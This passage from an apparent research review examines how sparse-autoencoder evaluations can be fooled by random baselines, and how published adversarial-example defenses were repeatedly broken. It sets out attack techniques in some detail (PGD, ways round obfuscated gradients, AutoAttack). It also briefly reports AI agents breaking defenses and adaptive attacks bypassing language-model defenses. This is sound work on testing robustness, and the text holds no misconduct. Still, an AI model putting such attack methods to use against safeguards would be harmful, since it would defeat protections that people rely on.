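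Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction almost certainly lies outside the permitted range of every feature. That rules out a near-exact match, but a partial match may be enough to score well. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and even that limit allows a cosine of 0.31 with a chosen concept.

The Frozen Decoder is more constrained, but labeling and probing use only the strengths z, not the decoder, and z comes from an encoder that this baseline trains in full. Its best version also draws its random directions to match the overall statistics of real activations. When the directions are drawn uniformly instead, the probing score falls from 0.69 to 0.67.

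The Frozen Encoder is the fairest test of the labels, because random weights determine what activates each feature. The metric distinguished this baseline from the trained SAE. Only about 30% of the baseline's features scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

The editing results are informative at only one of the three layers. At the other two, the trained SAEs scored 0.51–0.53 and the baselines 0.48–0.52. An edit that changed nothing would average 0.5, scoring 0 for altering the target fact and 1 for preserving the rest, so neither kind of SAE had much effect at those layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also treats the remaining layer as the informative one.

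The baselines show that an SAE can get good scores even when its directions are badly wrong. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses those scores to argue that the directions are right, but it doesn't mean that trained features are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs in general.

That leaves open whether the fault lies in the metrics, the labels or the SAEs themselves, and there is evidence against all three.

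### The metrics

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, which Chanin had helped create. The audit checked how much each score varied when a test was rerun on the same SAE with different random seeds, whether scores rose as SAEs trained, and whether they agreed with the ground truth on artificial data.

Two of the six metrics failed badly. Both test the effect of deleting the features most associated with a concept. Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether the deletion damages a probe for that concept more than probes for related ones. Spurious Correlation Removal measures whether it removes a bias from a classifier. When the tests deleted 500 features, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin also built a perfect SAE out of the true features of artificial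 data, and it scored below 11 of 35 ordinary SAEs on Spurious Correlation Removal.

Sparse probing did better. On artificial tasks about features that the SAEs had the capacity to learn, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with how well the SAEs had recovered the true directions. The most reliable version uses the 113 datasets from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* instead of the original five. But probing scores also saturate. With 16 features per probe, nearly every SAE was over 99% accurate at detecting single features, although the SAEs differed widely in quality.

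The audit also helps judge the gaps Korznikov and colleagues reported. Reseeding alone can produce a difference of up to 0.035 between two runs of the one-feature probing test, so the 0.03 gap between the trained SAE and the Frozen Decoder may be noise, although Korznikov and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over three seeds. For labeling, the corresponding figure is 0.016, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.87 is probably real, though small.

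Chanin could not check labeling or causal editing against ground truth, because both need real language and artificial features have no meaning to describe. Two of the three scores in the critique's headline therefore remain unvalidated.

### The labels

A feature's label can be wrong even when the feature detects a concept accurately. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, one feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

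A label can also make a feature sound more abstract than it is. Heap and colleagues show a feature from a random network whose three strongest examples are "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The labeling model described it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something, but the feature simply picks out the letters "Stark".

The usual scoring method does little to penalize overly broad labels, because it compares texts that activate a feature with random texts. Suppose a feature fires only on the word "oven" and its label is "cooking". Most random texts are not about cooking, so the label still scores well. Testing it on recipes that never mention an oven would show that the label is too broad.

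### The SAEs

Other problems would remain even with perfect labels and metrics. One is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They found features that seemed to mean "starts with S" but failed to fire on certain words starting with S, such as "short".

The training objective explains why. Suppose the SAE has one feature for "starts with S", with direction d₁, and one for the word "short", with direction d₂. To rebuild the activation for "short" it needs both:

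h = d₁ + d₂

An SAE can activate one fewer feature by changing the word feature's direction from d₂ to d₂ + d₁. The word feature then reconstructs the activation alone, and the general feature doesn't need to activate. The reconstruction is equally good, and the sparsity penalty is smaller. The general feature still looks right on most examples, so its label scores well, but someone who uses the feature as a detector will miss some words without warning. Better labeling wouldn't fix this, because the fault is in what SAEs learn to do.

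Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, questioned whether a single correct list of features exists for an SAE to find. They compared SAEs of different sizes and found that larger ones contain features with information missing from the smaller ones. They also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, and it broke many of them into parts. For example, a feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The features that a network appears to have therefore depend partly on the size chosen for the SAE.

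Chance also affects which features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data with different random seeds, and only about 30% of the features were shared. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) suggests that the overlap depends heavily on the number of features. Two SAEs with 512 features shared 92% of them, while two with 32,768 shared 55%. About half to three quarters of the features also had a match in every larger dictionary. This is some evidence that SAEs find a stable core of features, though far from a complete list.

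In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that rare features often disappear when someone rewords the text. They studied features that fire on 0.5–5% of inputs in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. With 32 features allowed per token, such a feature survived a paraphrase 65% of the time. With 128 allowed, it survived only 50% of the time, even though reconstruction improved. Allowing more features puts more of them close to the cutoff, so a slight change in wording can push one below it. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps active features ranked above their nearest competitors, which raised the survival rate by almost 9 percentage points. TopK did best on the artificial data, so doing well there doesn't guarantee stable features in a real model.

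### Tests that random features fail

Some tests do separate learned features from random ones, even when both get high labeling scores. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) repeated the comparison of trained and random networks on GPT-2 and again found high labeling scores for both. But the features from the random network did not reappear when the researchers trained another SAE with a new seed.

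Makelov and colleagues used a task that researchers already understood in detail, in which GPT-2 must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that an SAE with frozen random directions was much worse than trained SAEs at controlling the answer with a few edits. This is a more demanding causal test than RAVEL at the two uninformative layers, but it covers only one narrow task.

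*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE features to find corresponding items in different collections, such as formal mathematics and program code. The researchers committed beforehand to describing their contribution differently if a random encoder of the same size did about as well on half of the tests. The SAE did significantly better on 16 of the 17 tests. The random encoder was not a perfect match, since 11% of its features never fired in a calibration sample, but the SAE's lead on formal mathematics was large.

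Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested features by what happens when they are gone. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds on each of three setups, using two image-recognition networks, and paired a sample of features one to one with features in the other SAEs that pointed in similar directions. Then Li removed the two features of each pair separately from the network and compared the resulting changes in the output, δ and δ′:

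ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. When both SAEs were trained, between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the setup. None passed when the second SAE had random directions, which is unsurprising because removing something along a random direction could hardly reproduce the effect of removing a learned one. The results for trained SAEs are more useful. In the worst setup, 88% of the pairs failed, so a researcher who edits a network through a feature from one SAE can't assume that the matching feature from another seed would have the same effect.

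Beating random features is also a weak test of an SAE. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a dictionary without any SAE training, from the table of weights that a language model uses to turn its final activations into scores for the next word. On sparse probing, the dictionary's accuracy above chance was 92–100% of a trained SAE's. At one layer, with a single feature per probe, it scored 0.795 and the SAE 0.797. This dictionary is far from random, since it comes from the model's learned weights, but it takes almost no compute to make, and one copy did about as well as separate SAEs trained for four different layers.

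## What happened when researchers broke adversarial defenses?

The arguments over sparse autoencoders were largely about which scores to trust. Claims about defenses against adversarial examples are much easier to check. They state that a classifier will still label a certain share of images correctly even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to a certain amount. From 2017 on, a fairly small group of researchers checked dozens of these claims and found that most were false.

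### How a break works

A complete claim also states what the attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the example of 90% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full access to the network. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is about 8 of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image. Researchers call such conditions a threat model.

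The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from an image x with the correct label y and computes the gradient of the loss L, which measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. This is much the same calculation as for a gradient saliency map, but the attacker uses the result to alter the image:

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

Each step moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that makes the answer more wrong. Proj then pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit. After a hundred to several thousand steps, the researcher checks whether the label has changed. The classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still gets right.

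An attack searches for adversarial examples, so it can only give an upper bound on a defense's robust accuracy. If the search fails on an image, a better one might still find an adversarial example. A weak attack therefore makes a defense look strong, and the people who build a defense usually choose the attack used to test it in their paper.

### Seven of nine defenses

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later Athalye and colleagues examined the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, in a paper that won an award at ICML. They left out defenses with mathematical proofs and tested the nine others that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access. They tested each one under its paper's own threat model, so a successful attack contradicted the paper's claim.

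Seven of the nine relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. PGD works only if the gradient points toward a mistake. A defense can spoil the gradient while leaving the adversarial examples where they were, so that the attack gets lost and the classifier seems robust. This happened in three ways:

- Some defenses included a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attackers ran the step as usual, but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient.
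- Others added randomness, so that a gradient from one run was misleading in the next. The attackers averaged the gradient over many runs.
- Others passed the image through a long chain of calculations, along which the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. The attackers approximated the chain or rewrote the problem to avoid it.

Thermometer encoding is an example of the rounding problem. With ten levels, it turns a brightness of 0.66 into 1111110000. A brightness of 0.67 gives the same code, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot use it. But 0.71 gives 1111111000, and enough such changes can still alter the label. The classifier kept 50% accuracy against a special attack that the designers had built for their encoding. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if each digit rose gradually from 0 to 1, and accuracy fell to 0%.

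The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly. They reported 80% accuracy for the combination, but the new attack reduced it to 30%, whereas adversarial training alone kept about 50%. Adding the encoding had made the classifier easier to fool, apparently because the classifier had trained against an attack that was too weak.

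These were the results for all nine, leaving out any added adversarial training:

| Defense | What it does | Accuracy under the new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns brightness into rows of ones and zeros | 0 |
| Input transformations | Compress or rebuild the image first | 0 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly switches off units | 0 |
| Randomization | Randomly resizes and pads the image | 0 |
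| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distance from their neighbors | 5 |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward a more probable one | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | Swaps the image for the closest one a generator can make | 55 |
| Adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on examples made for another network | 15 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the datasets and limits differ. Defense-GAN is the only defense the attacks didn't fully break. Athalye and colleagues argue that a perfect version would have 0% accuracy, and that the real one survives some attacks because it finds the closest image imprecisely. The researchers who introduced local intrinsic dimensionality hadn't proposed it as a defense, but they did argue that it was hard to evade.

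Athalye and colleagues couldn't push the accuracy of the two forms of adversarial training below what the papers had claimed. One of those papers had claimed only 16%, because its authors had already run a strong attack.

Some of the papers whose defenses were broken had reported evidence against their own claims. A network defended with thermometer encoding was 80% accurate against an attacker with full access to it, but only 67% accurate against adversarial examples made for a different network. Athalye and colleagues listed this pattern among five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. The others are that an attack works better with one big step than with many small ones, that an attack with no limit on pixel changes still fails on some images, that random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks don't, and that raising the limit on pixel changes doesn't help the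 attacker.

### Writing down how to test

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues then published guidelines for testing defenses, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). One of the nine co-authors, Ian Goodfellow, had helped invent thermometer encoding, a defense that had failed publicly. Another was Aleksander Mądry, whose adversarial training had survived.

Under the guidelines, a defense needs a threat model precise enough that an experiment could contradict the claim. An attack counts as a break only if it stays within that threat model, though fooling the defense with other kinds of change is still useful research. The most important recommendation is that defenders use adaptive attacks, which means working out what might defeat their own defense and then trying hard to do it. Existing attacks were tuned on existing defenses and may fail against a new one for trivial reasons.

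They also ask researchers to publish their code and trained models. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defenses as attacking them.

A long checklist of common mistakes follows, with a warning that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A defense could satisfy every item and still be completely ineffective, and some of the strongest known defenses did not satisfy them all.

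### Thirteen more

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether testing had improved. It clearly had in one respect, as the share of defenses whose authors tested them with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defenses from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, all with code that was public or available on request.

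Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they chose. Most gave no more protection than an ordinary baseline model. The researchers picked the defenses for their variety of ideas rather than at random, but they did so beforehand and reported every result.

The original tests had failed for mundane reasons. Many authors reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Others had the attack optimize the wrong objective. Suppose a defense combines a classifier with a detector, and the attack searches for an image that maximizes the sum of two scores, one for fooling each. The highest total may come from an image that thoroughly fools the classifier but not the detector, so even a perfect search can miss an image that fools both.

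Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defenses, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the defense papers. They called the problem "methodological rather than technical". They suspected that earlier papers on broken defenses had contributed to it by showing only the final, successful attack, so they described their own work from the first reading of each paper through to the successful attack.

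They also wrote to the team behind each defense before publishing, and offered code or adversarial examples so that the team could check the results. One team did not reply. All the others acknowledged that the attacks worked, which is clearer agreement than any of the disputes over explanation methods reached.

### Why the same failures recurred

Carlini had expected to find that defenses had "undeniably" improved. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, an essay published alongside the study, Carlini (2020) gives credit for effort, because only three of the thirteen papers included no serious attempt to break their own defense. But the defenses failed for the same reasons as before, often because they made the gradient hard to follow. Some of the papers even contained long arguments that their defenses avoided this problem.

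The essay names three causes. One is that defenses are hard to test properly, particularly for people trained in machine learning rather than security. Another is that too few reviewers can tell a good test from a bad one. The third is that each big conference was receiving 50 to 100 defense papers, so some would reach only reviewers without the expertise, and a few bad ones would get in by luck.

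The remaining cause is incentives. Someone who has spent six months building a defense gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely accept negative results. Few people will spend weeks on good tests that nobody requires and that can only lose them a publication. Carlini does not accuse anyone of running weak tests on purpose.

Carlini also blamed reviewers for expecting defenses to do too much. They were rejecting papers that claimed modest protection under narrow conditions and accepting ones that claimed strong protection against everything, which were nearly always wrong.

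### Standard attacks and a leaderboard

One way to avoid relying on authors to attack their own defenses well is to give everyone the same strong attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks without manual tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD, one looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and one does not use gradients.

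One improvement fixes a problem that can arise by accident. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a score of 10, "dog" 6 and "truck" 2. Multiplying all its scores by 100 changes none of its decisions, but the probability of "cat" now rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. PGD stops working on a classifier that is no more robust than before. Croce and Hein replaced the loss with a ratio:

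−(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

z_y is the score of the correct label, z_other is the highest score among the wrong labels, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. For the cat, the formula gives −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than 10%. Some of these papers had tried to follow the 2019 guidelines.

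*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) then made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard. An earlier site, RobustML, had collected authors' claims about their own defenses and relied on other researchers to send in attacks, but too few did. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry, flags results that look unreliable and invites outsiders to try stronger attacks. It soon had more than 120 evaluations.

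Tramèr and colleagues had argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, and RobustBench deals with this partly by excluding classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimization while labeling an image. These categories are close to the three kinds of obfuscated gradients. The restrictions make the scores more believable but leave out whole families of defenses, and Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the ranking. Croce and Hein likewise offered AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

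The leaderboard also shows some progress. In the 2018 tests, adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. By March 2021, the top entry for the same dataset and practically the same limit had reached 66.56%, helped by extra training data.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that AutoAttack changes images so much that simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that it becomes less effective at higher resolutions. The objection about resolution is a fair warning about results on small images, but the one about detectors is weaker because AutoAttack isn't designed to evade them. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods in 2017, which is a good reason to expect that an attacker who tried to avoid detection would often succeed.

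### A checklist that gave false assurance

Athalye and colleagues had said that their five warning signs might not catch every case. But researchers began to use them as a test, and claimed that a defense with none of the signs did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues reported a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022).

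Popovic and colleagues tested parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside the network and whose inventors had reported none of the five signs. They used photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and allowed each pixel to change by up to 4/255. After adversarial training, an ordinary network kept 50.9% accuracy under PGD, and a network with noise added to its weights kept 60.6%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 runs, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise. They found the same pattern under PGD for every variant they tried, including one based on a transformer.

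The signs probably didn't reveal this because they are mostly comparisons between attacks. If noise weakens all the gradient attacks somewhat, the stronger ones can still outperform the weaker ones, and nothing looks wrong. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the test, but they don't promise that this would catch everything either.

A checklist can still reveal flaws in a test, even if it can't prove that the test is sound. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, examined Sabre, a defense whose paper a leading security conference had accepted that year. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a picture of the Sabre paper, and GPT-4 found two results that could not be right. In one, the classifier was more accurate under attack than without it. In the other, the classifier kept about 93% accuracy when the attacker could change each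 pixel by up to 0.5, which is enough to turn any image solid gray.

The cause was a bug in one line of the evaluation code. When Carlini corrected it, robust accuracy dropped to 0%. Sabre's developers acknowledged this and changed the defense, but Carlini broke the new version too. The same thing happened twice more within about a month. The field had by then had guidelines for five years, but neither Sabre's developers nor the reviewers had applied them.

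### Breaks without new ideas

Another case from 2024 went more smoothly. A defense called "ensemble everything everywhere" combines a network's predictions from several layers and from noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. Its developers had tested it with AutoAttack. They also had other, seemingly persuasive evidence. When an attack pushed an image toward "cat", the changes looked like parts of a cat, as they had with earlier robust classifiers.

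Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defense with its public code and added known techniques one by one. These are the results on 100 images from CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 |
| Attacking a copy that simply averages the predictions | 32.6 |
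| Also averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5 |
| Also more steps and a different loss | 11.3 |

The cat-like changes were real, but they were no evidence of robustness, just as a convincing saliency map is no evidence of faithfulness.

In the first version of the attackers' report, a bug let the changes to the images grow to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's developers, found the bug, and the attackers corrected their results and thanked him. The defense still failed under the corrected attack. Both sides could settle whether the changes were too large by measuring the altered images.

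Zhang and colleagues remarked that breaking a defense no longer seems to require new research ideas and is now mainly a matter of applying known techniques rigorously. A researcher therefore gains less from breaking one. Carlini, Rando and colleagues note in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) that researchers typically don't count breaking a single defense as a contribution. Published attack papers instead tend to identify a new kind of failure and break eight, nine, ten or thirteen defenses at once.

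*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can break adversarial defenses. While building it, the researchers found 211 suitably varied defense papers with public code but could run the code from only 46, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. Nobody knows how many of the others would survive a serious attack. In the version published at ICML 2025, the best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of a set rewritten as exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the real ones, and the later Claude Opus 4 broke 30%.

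### Doubts about progress

After a decade of this work, the surviving defenses are few and limited. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training scales poorly to larger models, protects only against the kind of change used in training, and makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. Defenses with mathematical guarantees are slow, and the guarantees typically don't cover all changes that are too small for people to see.

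In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues call resistance to small pixel changes a "toy" problem that is still largely unsolved. They doubt that a field that struggled with it will do better on language models, where it is hard even to define a successful attack. Their assessment is compatible with the leaderboard gains. A top score of about 67% was a real improvement on 47%, but an attacker could still fool the classifier on a third of the images.

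Outside testing may also have depended on the conditions of the time. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) counted more than 50 defenses from leading conferences that other researchers later bypassed. They thought outside researchers were unlikely to repeat this with language models, because the models are expensive to run, automatic attacks are weak, and many researchers would lack the resources or the incentive. At least some outside testing has continued. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports adaptive attacks that get past defenses for language models.

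## Were interpretability critiques rewarded less than broken defenses?

Athalye and colleagues won one of the two best paper awards at ICML 2018 for breaking the ICLR defenses. The best-known critiques of explanation methods did slightly worse on prizes but were about as influential.

The ranks in this table come from the March 2026 edition of Paper Digest, a service that lists the most influential papers from each conference and year. A dash marks a missing figure.

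| Paper | Venue | Recognition there | Paper Digest rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, on broken defenses | ICML 2018 | Best paper award | 3 |
| Adebayo and colleagues, on saliency maps | NeurIPS 2018 | Spotlight | 10 |
| Jain and Wallace, against attention | NAACL 2019 | Accepted | 4 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter, in reply | EMNLP 2019 | Accepted | 10 |
| Hewitt and Liang, on probes | EMNLP 2019 | Best paper runner-up | – |
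| Heap and colleagues, on SAEs and random networks | ICLR 2026 | Poster | – |
| Chanin, on SAE benchmarks | ICML 2026 | On the program | – |

Paper Digest also gives all four ranked papers an "impact factor" of 9. Its ranks only compare papers from the same conference and year. So Jain and Wallace's fourth place at NAACL, a conference on language processing, doesn't mean that more people cite them than cite Adebayo and colleagues, who came tenth at the much larger NeurIPS.

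Both sides of the attention dispute did well, since the reply to Jain and Wallace is also in the top ten of its conference. A paper claiming that a broken defense still worked would have been very unlikely to do as well, because anyone could have checked the claim by running the attack.

One prize is weak evidence of a difference between two fields. A single committee chose two papers that year, and most attack papers won no award. Carlini, who shared the award, still complained two years later that conferences rarely accept negative results.

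It is too early to judge the SAE critiques by citations. Heap and colleagues first posted theirs in January 2025, a year before ICLR 2026 accepted it. *A is for Absorption* got into NeurIPS in 2025, according to a personal list of conference papers, *NeurIPS 2026 Interpretability Papers*. Korznikov and colleagues' paper on random baselines has been out as a preprint since February 2026. Acceptance by itself is a real but fairly common reward. NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of main-track papers in 2025 (5,290 of 21,575), according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

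Prize committees sometimes honor papers that correct earlier views. 鉅亨網's *ICML 2026開幕 擴散模型包攬大獎 DeepSeek成為焦點* (2026), a report by a Taiwanese financial news site, names two outstanding papers from ICML 2026. One found that diffusion language models are burdened in training by their freedom to write text in an order other than left to right, which researchers had seen as an advantage. None of the winners in the report is a critique of interpretability.

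### What the reviewers of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* wanted

The public NeurIPS reviews of Adebayo and colleagues' paper were less enthusiastic than its later reputation suggests. One of the three reviewers rated it marginally below acceptance. Another gave it a 7 for novelty and potential impact but would not have argued too strongly against rejection. The third raised the score to 8 after the authors responded with more methods and some results on ImageNet.

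The reviewers found the tests original, well motivated and easy to run, and none complained that the paper was negative. They treated it largely as a proposal for a new method. One suggested naming the test so that other researchers could cite it and optimize for it, but also pointed out that it can only identify bad explanations, so optimizing for it would not advance the field much. Another asked for a recommendation on which saliency methods to use.

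Most of the criticism was about claims that went beyond the experiments. One reviewer asked the authors to write "model parameters" instead of "properties of the model", because the architecture matters too. All three reviewers doubted the comparison with edge detectors, and two asked for measurements of the similarity. The third reviewer also questioned the test with shuffled labels, since memorizing an image may require the same features as classifying it.

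Some of these comments anticipated later research. One reviewer asked what would happen if the authors randomized the layers from the input upward, which Hedström and colleagues did six years later. The reviewer also noticed that the Guided GradCAM maps looked pixel-for-pixel identical to the guided backpropagation maps, and said this should not happen. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed a bug that affected both methods, though it may not explain what the reviewer saw.

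I see no bias against critiques in these reviews, but they are reviews of a paper that was accepted partly because it offered a new test. The two prizewinning papers in the table also offered reusable methods (attack techniques and control tasks). But Jain and Wallace's paper was widely read even though it offered no remedy, so a critique can become influential without one.

### What do citations measure?

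Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, studied how interpretability research influences the rest of language processing. They started with every paper published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading conferences in the field. They then added the papers that cite this set and the papers it cites, which gave a network of 185,384 papers. They also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

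A few famous papers can account for most of a field's citations, so Mosbach and colleagues compared random pairs of papers instead of totals. For two groups A and B from the same year, they estimated

P(a random paper from A has more citations than a random paper from B)

A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper. Only the conference tracks on ethics and large language models did better that year. Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the field.

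But researchers cited the influential interpretability papers mostly as background, less often for methods, and least often to compare results. They cited the most popular papers from other areas mainly for methods, which is unsurprising because many of those papers introduced models or datasets. Of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, 28 showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper, according to a measure used by the search engine Semantic Scholar.

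Background citations are weak evidence that a critique had influence, but some citations do reflect real changes. Mosbach and colleagues looked at 456 papers that drew heavily on one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. More than a third of those from outside interpretability proposed new methods.

The survey was also mostly favorable. All but five respondents considered interpretability important, and only nine said it did not affect their work. Respondents tended to think progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. About a tenth of the answers on what the field lacked mentioned agreement on reliable methods, the problem most of the critiques address.

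The study covers interpretability as a whole and does not separate out the critiques, which is a large gap for comparing critics with attackers. Its definition includes almost any paper that seeks a deeper understanding of how a model behaves. The initial set leaves out NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, as well as company websites and forums, where much of the work on SAEs appeared. The survey respondents were mostly early in their careers, with 41% PhD students and only five full professors. Semantic Scholar's labels for why one paper cites another could show whether attack papers get more citations for their methods, but Mosbach and colleagues did not make that comparison.

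### Missing critiques and famous names

Every critique in the table passed peer review. To compare the two fields fairly, we would need to know how many critiques people submitted, how many the conferences rejected, and roughly how many nobody wrote up. Without those numbers, we can't rule out that reviewers treated most critics badly, even though a few famous papers succeeded.

The evidence about unsuccessful critiques is mostly anecdotal. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) collects cases from across machine learning. It is by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, who acknowledge relying on anecdotes and personal experience. In one case, a researcher found that a new training algorithm had looked good in a paper because it was compared with a badly tuned rival. The researcher said publicly that the community would not value a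 paper about this, and described the problem only on Twitter. In another, Andreas Kirsch sent a critical study to TMLR, a journal that explicitly invites reproducibility work, and still had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers.

None of these cases is an interpretability critique, and each is known from only one side's account. Still, they make it plausible that critiques were received less well than the visible record suggests.

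Schaeffer and colleagues also mention a case from research on adversarial examples, where critics supposedly do best. "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", a critique in the online journal Distill, has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticizes. It disputed an account of why adversarial examples exist, so it was closer to a critique of an explanation than to an attack on a defense. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the gap to Distill's lower visibility than the big conferences, but a short comment on a very famous paper would probably have a small fraction of that paper's citations wherever it appeared.

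Well-known authors complicate the comparison. Adebayo's coauthors included Ian Goodfellow, who was already famous for his work on generative models and adversarial examples. Percy Liang was a prominent researcher in natural language processing. Their names may have attracted readers who would have ignored the same results from an unknown student. Carlini's reputation may also have drawn readers to the attack papers, so it isn't clear which field this favors.

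### Should conferences have a track for refutations?

Schaeffer and colleagues want big conferences to create a track for papers that challenge earlier work, partly because conferences sometimes give prizes to papers that other researchers later dispute. In 2022, ICML gave an outstanding paper award to a paper on training private models with condensed datasets. Carlini and two colleagues responded that its method was no more private than a naive baseline, and that one assumption in its proof was stronger than the conclusion. In 2023, ICML gave the same award to a paper on optimization. Another critic said its main contribution was eight years old.

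Journals can correct such papers after publication or force their retraction, but machine-learning conferences generally leave this to the authors. ICLR lets anyone comment on submissions, but Schaeffer and colleagues say that the comments are seen by few people and carry little weight. They don't expect better reviewing to solve the problem, because reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, and finding and proving a deep flaw can take much longer.

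The conferences already accept critiques in their main tracks, and NeurIPS gave an award to a 2021 paper that questioned years of apparent progress in reinforcement learning. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because reviewers who don't care about the original paper won't care about its refutation, and reviewers with ties to the original may oppose it. A separate track could have its own standards and link each critique to its target, so that readers of one would find the other. Its reviewers would judge papers on whether they were rigorous, addressed a central claim, helped to correct the record, and mattered to the field.

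They answer two further objections. One is that the track would attract nitpicking and personal attacks, which they hope to prevent with these standards and by letting the criticized authors respond. The other is that refutations can be wrong too, and their example is the faulty first version of the attack on "ensemble everything everywhere".

The saliency dispute somewhat supports involving the criticized authors. Sundararajan and Taly's objections to the 2018 workshop paper led to a more careful claim about integrated gradients in the NeurIPS version. But authors with a reputation to protect could use their role to delay a sound critique, so the organizers would still need independent reviewers.

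A separate track might also be less prestigious than the main one, and the best critics would then avoid it. Schaeffer and colleagues point to the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021, when its organizers thought researchers had too little incentive to work on them. That is a reasonable precedent, but a refutation, unlike a benchmark, often gives other researchers nothing to use.

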